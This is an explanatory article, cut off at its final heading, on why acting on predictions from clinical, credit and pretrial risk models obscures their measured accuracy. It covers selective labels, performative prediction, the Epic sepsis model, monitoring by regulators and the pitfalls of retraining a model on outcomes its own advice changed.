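# Judging AI advice when acting on it changes or hides the outcome

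## What can no longer be seen once a warning is acted on?

Many of the warnings that professionals act on now come from computer systems. A hospital system predicts that a patient is heading for septic shock, a collapse in blood pressure caused by infection. A bank's system flags an account application as probable fraud, and a court's risk score rates a defendant as likely to miss trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use court risk scores of this kind. Here, "adviser" means any system or person that issues a prediction, warning or recommendation on which someone else may act. "Intervention" means whatever people do in response, such as a treatment, a refusal or a repair.

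People normally judge a forecaster by comparing the forecasts with what happened. An intervention makes that comparison unreliable because it can change what happens. If doctors treat a patient after a warning of shock and the shock never comes, the warning may have been right and the treatment effective, or the warning may have been wrong and the treatment unnecessary. The patient's chart would look the same either way. How much anyone can still learn about the adviser depends on which information is missing, as a small example can show.

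### Two advisers with the same clean record

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 cases would go wrong if left alone. Adviser A flags 200 cases and adviser B flags 400, and each catches all 100. Suppose also that people act on every warning and that the intervention always works.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 200 | 400 |
| True alarms, if nobody acts | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms, if nobody acts | 100 | 300 |
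| Misses, if nobody acts | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless cases left unflagged | 800 | 600 |
| Bad outcomes on record after people act | 0 | 0 |

Precision is the share of warnings that would have come true without an intervention. It is 100/200, or 50%, for A and 100/400, or 25%, for B. B causes 300 needless interventions and A causes 100. Neither precision nor the number of needless interventions can be computed from the records, because nothing bad happened in any flagged case, whether the alarm was true or false.

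Unflagged cases still show whether they were dangerous, because nobody intervened in them. Suppose a third adviser flags 200 of 1,000 cases, including 80 of the 100 dangerous ones. We can count the 20 bad outcomes among the 800 unflagged cases, but we can't work out what share of the dangerous cases the adviser missed. The true share is 20%, but once people have acted on the flagged cases, we can't tell which of them were dangerous. The share missed could be anywhere from about 9% (20/220, if all 200 flagged cases were dangerous) to 100% (20/20, if none were). Counting misses also favors overly cautious advisers, because one that flags all 1,000 cases can never have a recorded miss.

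If both advisers worked on interchangeable batches of cases, one could simply prefer A, which got the same result with half the interventions. A's 800 unflagged cases all ended well, so at most 200 cases in such a batch are dangerous, and B's precision is at most 50%. (A's precision could still be anything from 0 to 100%.) But advisers usually work in different hospitals or banks, and the hospital with 400 warnings may just have sicker patients. Someone who knew from earlier years that 100 in 1,000 such cases go wrong could also calculate each adviser's precision by dividing 100 by its number of warnings. But that rate comes from outside the record and holds only as long as the incoming cases have not changed.

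Interventions that sometimes fail leave a trace, but an ambiguous one. Let *e* be the share of threatened events that the intervention prevents, and assume that it never causes one. Then

observed rate of bad outcomes among flagged cases = precision × (1 − *e*).

An event rate of 10% among flagged cases could mean that the warnings had a precision of 50% and the intervention prevented four in five events, or that the warnings had a precision of 10% and the intervention had no effect. The outcomes of flagged cases therefore can't show how good the warnings were without separate evidence of how well the intervention works.

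### The outcome that did not happen

Statisticians describe the missing information with potential outcomes, which are what would happen to a case under each possible action. Each flagged case has one potential outcome with the intervention and another without it, and only the one for the action taken can be observed. A treated patient who stays well might have stayed well without the treatment, so that outcome alone doesn't show whether the treatment helped.

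That question about a single patient is harder than the corresponding question about a group. It requires knowing how the same person would fare both with and without the intervention, and as Liu and colleagues point out for defendants held in jail before trial, we cannot learn both from data alone. We also need an assumption such as monotonicity, which here would mean that the intervention never makes a case worse. For a group, we need only the untreated risk, which is the probability of the bad event if nobody intervenes beyond usual practice because of the advice. This risk is 50% among A's flagged cases, 25% among B's, and 10% in the whole batch. The definition allows for usual practice because patients whom no system has flagged still get ordinary care.

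A warning is normally meant to convey untreated risk, and the standard measures of a predictor's quality all depend on it. One of them is discrimination, the ability to rank cases. It is measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event had a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. Each of the 100 dangerous cases can be paired with each of the 900 harmless ones. For A, only the dangerous case is flagged in 800 of every 900 pairs, and both are flagged in the other 100, so the AUC is (800 + 50)/900, or 0.94. The same calculation for B gives (600 + 150)/900, or 0.83. After the interventions, no case with the event remains, so there are no pairs to compare and neither AUC can be calculated.

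Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If A gives each of its 200 warnings a 50% probability and 100 of those cases go wrong, it is perfectly calibrated. If people act on the warnings and none of the 200 cases goes wrong, the same 50% looks far too high. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe this with a system that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and a later evaluation finds fewer events than the system predicted. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes the same problem and explains that developers derived the predictions from a period when no one was intervening because of the model.

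Confounding is the distortion that arises when a factor that influences the decision to intervene also affects the outcome. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) gives the standard example, from a study of pneumonia patients arriving at hospital in Pittsburgh. A model trained on past records predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for others, because doctors had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose asthma doubles the untreated risk of death from 10% to 20%, and intensive care prevents three deaths in four. Recorded mortality would then be 5% with asthma and 10% without, and a doctor who relied on those figures would send home the patients at greater risk.

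The pneumonia case also shows that the problem can exist before the AI adviser does. Human judgment had already shaped the outcomes the model was trained on, so the model learned the results of treatment as though they were facts about the disease.

### Altered, absent or unrecorded

In the examples so far, the outcome exists but the intervention has changed it. A treated patient still has a blood pressure reading, but it reflects the treatment. Other decisions leave no outcome at all. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. A defendant in jail cannot fail to appear in court and has little chance to commit a new crime, so detention largely prevents both events that a pretrial risk score predicts. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) explains that when a bank blocks the opening of an account, no one can confirm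 that the account would have been used for fraud, whereas an account that the system lets through eventually proves fraudulent or honest. Banks commonly label the blocked applications as fraud in the data for the next model, so the system's predictions are recorded as if they were observed outcomes.

An event can also happen without being recorded. Doctors confirm a disease only in patients they send for a definitive test, so any disease in the other patients goes unrecorded. Medical statisticians have called the resulting error verification bias since the 1980s, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) discusses it for systems that look for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, in electrocardiograms. If a warning is what sends a patient for the test, outcomes are missing for patients without a warning instead of those with one. False alarms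 become visible because the test comes back negative, but misses stay hidden among the untested patients. An adviser with no recorded misses may therefore still have missed cases that nobody tested.

| What happens to the outcome | Example | Flagged cases | Unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intervention alters it | Treatment for threatened shock | Only the treated outcome is on record | Untreated outcome is on record |
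| It never comes about | Blocked account, refused loan | Blank | Outcome is on record |
| It occurs unrecorded | Disease in a patient nobody tests | Test result is on record | Blank |

An unrecorded disease still exists, so a hospital can find it by paying for more tests, but no measurement can show whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid. Someone has to grant loans to similar applicants or estimate the answer from applicants who received loans.

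Machine learning researchers use the term selective labels for data that records outcomes only for cases that received a certain decision, so refused loans and untested patients, for example, have none. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formally stating the problem in 2017, using bail as their main example. Treating patients raises a related problem, intervention effects, in which the outcome is visible under only one of the possible decisions. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes this from selective labels, where some people have no recorded outcome of the relevant kind at all. In child welfare, for example, an agency sees whether a child ends up in foster care only in the cases it chose to investigate.

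Selective labels change what a model learns to predict. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but the data only show whether applicants repay when a loan officer already expected them to. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this shift for decisions by human experts generally. The difference would disappear if officers approved loans at random, but they do not. Liu and colleagues cite work on credit in which tests on approved applicants gave systematically wrong estimates of a model's accuracy and fairness among all applicants.

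Even a recorded outcome may be a poor measure of the event that matters. Courts count re-arrests because they cannot count crimes, and re-arrests depend on what people report and where the police patrol. A released defendant with no new arrest may still have committed an offence. This gap would exist without any adviser, but it adds to the others. The score's predictions are untested for defendants in jail and only roughly tested for those released.

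### Rain, wheat and intensive care

Weather forecasters don't have this problem. People who hear that it will rain take umbrellas, but this doesn't affect whether it rains, so the forecast can be scored the next morning. Whether acting on a forecast can change the outcome depends more on what is predicted than on the subject. "You will get wet" is a forecast about the same afternoon, but the person who hears it can make it false by taking an umbrella.

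In machine learning, a prediction is called performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts, and the field now has a formal theory of such predictions. Acting on a self-defeating prediction makes it less likely to come true. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) discusses a 1963 example from the philosopher Roger Buck, in which an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never arrives. A self-fulfilling prediction becomes more likely to come true when it is acted on. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of an online platform that predicts a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently for that reason, and so makes a click more likely.

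A warning can make the predicted outcome less likely or more likely, depending on how doctors respond. A high predicted risk of shock prompts treatment, which tends to prevent the shock. A high predicted risk of death can make death more likely if doctors use it to decide who is beyond help. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a rule that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has previously had a stem-cell transplant. The patient does not get ECMO and dies, and the death is recorded as a correct prediction. The record would look the same if ECMO had been likely to save the patient.

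Zezulka and Genin argue that self-fulfilling predictions of high risk are the more insidious kind, and the pneumonia example supports this. If doctors sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores, more of them would die than the model predicted. Those deaths would be terrible, but someone would notice the error. The ECMO rule produces no such error, so people can take the accuracy of the prediction as proof that nothing else was possible. Zezulka and Genin add that self-defeat is often desirable, since a prediction of high risk should usually defeat itself, while a prediction of low risk should fulfil itself. By that standard, a warning that fails to come true may have worked as intended, but it may also have been a false alarm.

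The natural definition of a self-defeating prediction is one that proved false but would have come true had nobody heard it. Harel objects that scientists can never check what would have happened, and proposes comparing two periods instead. A prediction then counts as self-defeating if the same theory correctly predicted the same quantity in an earlier period, people later came to believe its predictions, and their reaction made a later prediction false. Researchers can look up what happened in both periods, but they may mistake the effect of anything else that changed between them for the effect of the prediction. If a hospital's sepsis warnings stop coming true after the system is installed, the hospital may have better treatment, or it may have healthier patients that year.

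### From bank runs to the year 2000

Economists and sociologists worried about these effects long before computers issued warnings. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative, widely known economic forecast would cause activity that changed the outcome, and concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the phrase, described a solvent bank ruined by a rumour of insolvency because depositors believed it and withdrew their money. He contrasted this with Halley's comet, since predictions of its return do not affect its orbit. Merton also saw the problem for evidence, observing that the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right from the start. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy" that makes itself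 false, only in a footnote.

Two papers answered the pessimists by asking whether a forecaster can publish a number that comes true after everyone has reacted to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, and Herbert Simon, in the same year, studied election forecasts that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Write *p* for the published forecast and *R*(*p*) for the outcome that follows, both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if *R*(*p*) = *p*. At least one such forecast must exist if *R* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. The graph of *R* then runs unbroken from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where *R*(*p*) = *p*.

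Suppose that 80% of the houses in a valley would flood if nobody expected it, and that publishing a forecast of *p* leads people to take precautions that reduce this share to *R*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*. If the forecast is 80%, only 32% of the houses flood, and the forecast looks far too high. If the forecast is 50%, exactly 50% flood, but the record still doesn't show that 80% would have flooded without precautions. An accurate forecast of this kind therefore doesn't solve the problem of judging a warning. Zezulka and Genin go further and reject such accuracy as a goal wherever predictions guide help to people, because the help is meant to improve the outcome rather than make the prediction correct.

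The result also has limits on its own terms. Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know the whole function *R*, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and may never find the number even though it exists. Continuity is also a strong assumption for the warnings considered here, because professionals often act at a threshold. Suppose a doctor treats every patient with a stated risk of 50% or more, and one patient's risk is 80% without treatment and 10% with it. No figure the adviser could state would be correct, because any figure of 50% or more leads to treatment and a true risk of 10%, while any lower figure leads to no treatment and a true risk of 80%.

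Outside the universities, the same difficulty is known as the preparedness paradox. Effective precautions limit the damage, and people conclude from the limited damage that the danger was small. Before 1 January 2000, organisations repaired software that could not handle dates in the new year. Little broke, and some people later called the work an overreaction. Similarly, when health officials contain a disease outbreak early, there are no mass deaths to show that the preparations were worthwhile. Critics and defenders of the precautions can both cite the limited damage, just as the owners of adviser A and adviser B can both cite a year without a bad outcome. Evidence that could settle the dispute would have to come from similar systems that nobody repaired. A holdout group, a set of randomly chosen cases for which someone withholds the advice, creates that comparison deliberately.

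## Does accuracy after deployment show whether the advice helps?

Accuracy after deployment doesn't by itself show whether a prediction model helps patients, because a model can lose accuracy by helping them or gain it by harming them. A hospital that recalculates a model's AUC and calibration on recent patients can therefore be wrong to keep the model when the figures hold steady, or to retrain it or switch it off when they fall.

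In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, half are at high risk of a serious complication and half are at low risk. Without treatment, 60% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group would have the complication. A model flags everyone in the high-risk group and only them. If no one is treated, its sensitivity, the share of patients with the complication whom it flagged, is 60 of 80, or 75%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the complication whom it left unflagged, is 80 of 120, or 67%. When a model gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which here is about 0.71.

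Now suppose that doctors treat every flagged patient and the treatment cuts their risk to 25%. Only 45 patients suffer the complication instead of 80. Sensitivity falls to 25/45 and specificity to 80/155, so the AUC drops to about 0.54, barely better than a coin toss. The model still ranks patients by untreated risk exactly as well as it did before. A better treatment would make it look worse still:

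| Risk in the flagged group after treatment | Complications among 200 patients | AUC on record |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (treatment has no effect) | 80 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 60 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 45 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 40 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 30 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the flagged patients do better than the unflagged ones. Anyone who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the model gave higher scores to patients at lower risk.

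### Victims of their own success

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more a model and its accompanying interventions improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. The speed depends partly on how many people act on the warnings. If doctors in the example treat only half of the flagged patients in the first year, the AUC is about 0.63. If they come to trust the model and treat all of them in the second year, the AUC drops to 0.54. On a chart, this drop would look like the model going out of date.

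Models also go out of date, which makes the chart hard to interpret. Mayo Clinic Platform's *lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) describes a test for data shift, a change over time in the patients or the records that makes old patterns unreliable. The AUC of a sepsis algorithm trained on intensive care records from 2008 to 2010 fell from 0.73 to below 0.60 by the end of 2015. That fall is about as large as the one in the example, where nothing was wrong with the model.

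Retraining a model makes sense if the patients have changed, but Lenert and colleagues warned that it may not be the best response when the interventions caused the decline in accuracy. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes research finding that using a model to adjust care can undermine the assumptions behind both that model and others in use.

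Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians follow them closely and the model appears to perform poorly, the hospital may have a reason to use it more widely instead of abandoning it. The measurement helps when nobody acts on the warnings, because the warnings then cannot have caused the fall in accuracy. But close adherence only shows that the advice had a chance to change outcomes, since clinicians can also follow bad advice closely.

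### A harmful model whose AUC rises

A self-fulfilling prediction can harm patients without any loss of accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A cancer center wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the side effects are severe, so it decides to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest. Researchers use the center's past records, from when every such patient received radiotherapy, to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the center stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy.

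Suppose, for example, that there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing tumors. With radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months, which gives an AUC of 0.60. Radiotherapy doesn't affect survival for patients with slow-growing tumors, but without it only 20 of those with fast-growing tumors survive. After the center adopts the model, 20 more patients die within six months and the AUC rises to 0.71. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the center has withdrawn treatment from the patients who needed it.

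Doctors do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Withholding treatment may well be right for many of these patients, but the score's accuracy can't show whether it is, for the same reason that the deaths under the ECMO rule couldn't show whether ECMO would have helped.

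### Reading harm from a change in AUC

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when this happens in a deliberately simple setting. The treatment and the outcome are both yes-or-no, and the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumor is growing fast. Before doctors have the model, they treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat exactly those patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, which means either those with the feature or those without it. The share of patients with the feature stays the same.

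They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful if one group's outcomes become worse than they were under the old policy. In this setting the treatment changes for only one group. Harm to that group is therefore also harm on average, and any change in the AUC must come from that group's outcomes. The AUC rises when the gap between the groups widens and falls when it narrows. Anyone who knows the earlier policy can then work out whether patients gained or lost:

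| Whom doctors treat under the model | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

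The example with 200 patients belongs in the top row and the radiotherapy example in the bottom row. In the second row, doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only high-risk patients. If the treatment was helping low-risk patients, losing it raises their risk towards that of the high-risk group, and the AUC falls because these patients are worse off.

Suppose doctors already know that a treatment helps both groups. The AUC must fall if they give it only to high-risk patients, and cannot fall if they give it only to patients with a good outlook. Whether patients gained depends only on the earlier policy. They gained if no one was treated before and lost if everyone was, so the AUC isn't needed to tell whether the new policy helped or harmed them. The change in AUC adds information only when it is unclear whether the treatment helps the group whose care has changed.

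The result doesn't depend on the model's accuracy before deployment either. A model with an excellent AUC on past records can be harmful under the same conditions as a mediocre one. So validating the model at other hospitals beforehand gives no assurance that acting on it will help.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also checked whether harmful self-fulfilling models require extreme conditions. They calculated AUCs and outcomes for a grid of more than 4,600 made-up settings, which the preprint of *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes in full. The feature was present in 20% or 50% of patients and multiplied the odds of the outcome by between 1.1 and 2.5. The treatment multiplied or divided the odds by up to 2.5, and its effect could differ between the groups by a similar factor. The results matched the table in every setting. They then kept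 only treatments that were beneficial on average, since regulators rarely let others onto the market. Harmful self-fulfilling models still appeared, some with AUC gains of more than 0.1, and they occurred even when the treatment's effect didn't differ greatly between the two groups. Ordinary treatment effects are therefore enough to produce such models, but the experiment used no patient data, so it doesn't show how many hospitals have one.

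The simple setting limits what a hospital can do with the table. Most real models use many features and give a continuous score, and before deployment doctors rarely treated everyone or no one, but chose the patients who looked ill to them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work. They recommend the table only for looking back at a model that someone deployed without a proper evaluation. Even then, a hospital that has started to admit sicker patients can't rely on it.

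### Why calibration should break

The result on calibration is simpler, and its proof takes only a few steps. For each group of patients,

change in event rate = change in the share treated × effect of treatment on the event rate.

If the model was calibrated before deployment, each group's score equals its old event rate, such as 60% and 20%. If the model is still calibrated afterwards, each score also equals the group's new event rate. The old and new rates are therefore the same, so the left side of the equation is zero. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so in each group, either doctors treat patients as they did before, or the change in treatment makes no difference to the outcome.

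In the example with 200 patients, doctors went from treating none of the flagged group to treating all of it, and the treatment lowered the event rate by 35 percentage points. That drop made the score of 60% wrong, and the score could have stayed right only if the treatment had prevented no events.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decision-making. That seems a little too strong, because their theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the cancer center had instead stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumors, their survival would not have changed and the model would have stayed calibrated, but the patients would have avoided the side effects.

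The proof also assumes that each score corresponds to a single group of patients. In practice, a score of 60% covers many kinds of patients. If treatment lowers the risk to 40% for half of them and raises it to 80% for the other half, the observed rate is still 60%, and the calibration chart would look perfect even though some patients were harmed. Still, the theorem implies that unchanged calibration after deployment, usually taken as a good sign, is a reason for a hospital to check whether anyone is acting on the model's predictions.

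### High risk and high benefit

Even if a hospital could measure how well a model predicts patients' risk without treatment, it would not know how much good the model does. In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models*, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) imagine two models that each catch 100 of the 200 patients who would have a bad outcome without treatment. The first catches mostly patients who are too ill for treatment to help, while the second catches mostly patients who would respond. Both have a sensitivity of 50%, but the second prevents far more bad outcomes.

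If nobody was acting on the model when the hospital collected its past records, the number of true alarms in them is the maximum number of events that acting on the model could have prevented. In the example with 200 patients, that maximum was 60, and treatment prevented 35. Schuler and colleagues add that true alarms allow a fair comparison between two models if the treatment prevents the same proportion of events in every kind of patient. If it prevents half of them, acting on a model with 100 true alarms prevents 50 events, and acting on one with 80 prevents 40. The radiotherapy example shows how badly the assumption of equal proportions can fail.

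Hospital models that update their scores during a patient's stay are even harder to judge. Once an alert changes the treatment, the patient's later readings change too, so old records no longer show what the model would have predicted next.

### The disputed sepsis scores

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case in which these problems occur together. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a validation study in which the model performed poorly. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the AUC was 0.63, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis on record.

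Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that their work offers a new way to interpret this validation. A low AUC can occur because a model generalizes poorly or because its alerts led doctors to prevent sepsis. If the alerts were the cause, hospitals that dropped the model because of its low AUC would have harmed patients.

The evidence makes that unlikely here. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They looked for the moment when clinicians first seemed to suspect it, which they took to be the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases this came before the patient met the formal criteria. The results depended heavily on which predictions they counted:

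| Predictions counted | AUC | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so its score partly reflected a doctor's existing concern. Some of the drop occurred because less information is available about a patient early in a stay. A simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also declined, from 0.60 to 0.51. But an AUC of 0.47 means that the Epic model gave no useful ranking when a warning would have told doctors something new.

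Kamran and colleagues also note that the 2021 validation excluded hospital stays in which an alert could have gone out, and that its results were similar to theirs. Alerts that nobody received can't have prevented any sepsis. So prevented sepsis doesn't explain this model's low AUC, although it can lower the AUC of a successful model. People could offer the same explanation for any model with disappointing figures, and it is credible only when someone has checked it in this way.

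Results from other evaluations of the same version vary. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs range from 0.47 to 0.83, and the lowest matches the AUC from Kamran and colleagues' strictest count. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally had lower and more variable AUCs in hospitals than the company had reported. Differences in patients and counting methods, along with the effects of alerts, could all contribute, but the AUCs alone don't show how much each one does.

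### Alerts that create their own confirmation

The second version of the sepsis model scores much better, but here the worry is that the score may be too high. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems while the model was sending live alerts. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

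Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient's organ function had worsened and clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a clinician to place those orders. The patient may then count as a sepsis case, and the alert as correct. A patient with sepsis whom nobody tests or treats never counts as a miss. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They call changes in clinicians' behavior after deployment a widely recognized problem with no standard solution, citing a 2025 paper by Ansari and colleagues on monitoring prediction models in use.

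They offer two reassurances. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four systems, and the hospitals were already receiving alerts from the first version, so switching to the new model was less disruptive than a first installation would have been. Both points help, but neither is conclusive. The rate could also stay level if alerts prevented some cases while adding others to the records. And the first version ran silently during the study, so only the second version could prompt orders that confirmed its own alerts. Any inflation would therefore favor the second version when the two are compared. The first version's AUC in that comparison was between 0.65 and 0.84.

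Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently at the same time, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. They also did not measure whether the model reduced deaths. An AUC of 0.92 is good evidence that the scores agree with what clinicians later recorded, but it does not show whether any patient was better off.

### What regulators watch

Regulators have mostly asked for monitoring of predictive performance, which is misleading in these examples. Van Amsterdam and colleagues looked at two sets of guiding principles from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one from 2021 on good machine learning practice and one from 2023 on planning model updates in advance. Both mention monitoring for safety after deployment, but they seem to focus on predictive performance. A 2023 paper from the European Medicines Agency on AI in the life cycle of medicines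 recommended monitoring only predictive performance. The radiotherapy model would pass such a check, while the model that prevented 35 complications would appear to fail.

Rules on reporting have a similar gap. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a widely used guideline for publishing prediction models, does not require researchers to report how treatment prompted by a model might affect the model's performance. Price, in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, observes that people sometimes, but not always, report obvious injuries to the FDA. Regular reporting doesn't cover a model that works worse for some groups or fits badly into a hospital's routines. A model that leads doctors to withhold a useful treatment would probably go unnoticed too.

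*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), a paper with four FDA scientists among its six authors, calls the problem of treatment changing the predicted outcome "confounding medical interventions". The simplest response is to monitor only untreated patients, because treatment has not changed their outcomes. But a doctor who leaves a high-scoring patient untreated usually has a reason, so these patients may not resemble the treated ones, and correcting for that requires statistical assumptions. Feng and colleagues also used simulations to study how too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated. If doctors treat nearly everyone with a high score, very few untreated high-scoring patients remain for checking the model's predictions.

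Van Amsterdam and colleagues want to monitor patient outcomes and changes in treatment instead. In the first example, counting complications among all 200 patients would have revealed a fall from 80 to 45 while the AUC got worse. In the radiotherapy example, counting deaths would have revealed a rise from 100 to 120 while the AUC improved. Such counts are easy to make, but they compare one period with another, and a new drug or a milder winter could produce the same change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a cluster randomized trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients over the same period.

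## What happens when a model is retrained on outcomes its own advice changed?

When a model's accuracy seems to fall, the usual remedy is to refit it to recent patients. But if doctors have been acting on the model's scores, those patients' outcomes partly reflect the treatment they received, and the new model can be more dangerous than the old one. *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues) illustrates this with pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure and can seriously harm mother and baby. A score called ASPRE estimates the risk early in pregnancy. It helps doctors decide who should take aspirin, which makes pre-eclampsia less likely but carries a slight risk.

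Suppose 60% of women with the same features would develop pre-eclampsia under usual care. The score flags them, doctors give nearly all of them aspirin, and only 2% develop the condition. Someone then refits the score to these records. Similar women now get a score of about 2%, so doctors have no reason to pay them special attention. Their risk rises to about 70%, higher than the 60% they would have faced without any score.

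The risk can end up above its earlier 60% because, under usual care, doctors were already giving aspirin to some of these women on their own judgment, and a reassuring score can stop them from doing so. The figures would fit if the risk without any aspirin were 70% and doctors had been treating about 15% of the group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues chose the 70% as an illustration rather than measuring it, and they describe the effect as somewhat exaggerated.

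The pneumonia model made a similar mistake about patients with asthma, but in that case doctors' own judgment had lowered the recorded risk, whereas here the previous model's success lowered it. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this kind of refitting "naive updating". They compare it to flu vaccination. A high risk of flu persuades people to get vaccinated, the next assessment finds a low risk, and someone concludes that vaccination is no longer necessary.

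### One score settles and another swings

The 70% would not last either, because those cases would enter the records for the next refit. The long-run result depends on how doctors respond to the score. Suppose two hospitals each have a group of patients whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Every year, each hospital refits its score perfectly to the previous year's outcomes.

Doctors at the first hospital treat in proportion to the score, so a score of 0.30 leads them to treat 30% of the group. The risk is then

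risk = 0.5 − 0.4 × score.

Doctors at the second hospital treat everyone with a score above 0.3 and no one else.

| Year | Score, first hospital | Resulting risk | Score, second hospital | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The first hospital's score settles near 0.36, where the score equals the resulting risk. That 36% is the risk when doctors treat 36% of the patients, which they do only because the score is 0.36. It differs from both the untreated risk and the treated risk.

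The second hospital's score alternates between 0.5 and 0.1 forever. It is always wrong by 40 percentage points about the current year's patients, because it exactly matches the previous year's results. Patients who arrive in an even year go untreated because successful treatment the year before lowered the score.

The second hospital might try to reduce the swings by refitting the model to all its past records instead of only the latest year. With equal numbers of patients each year, the score would then run 0.50, 0.30, 0.37, 0.30, 0.34, 0.30 and so on, approaching 0.3. It would still cross the threshold every year, so doctors would still treat everyone one year and no one the next, even though the score would look nearly settled on a chart.

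### Performative risk and stability

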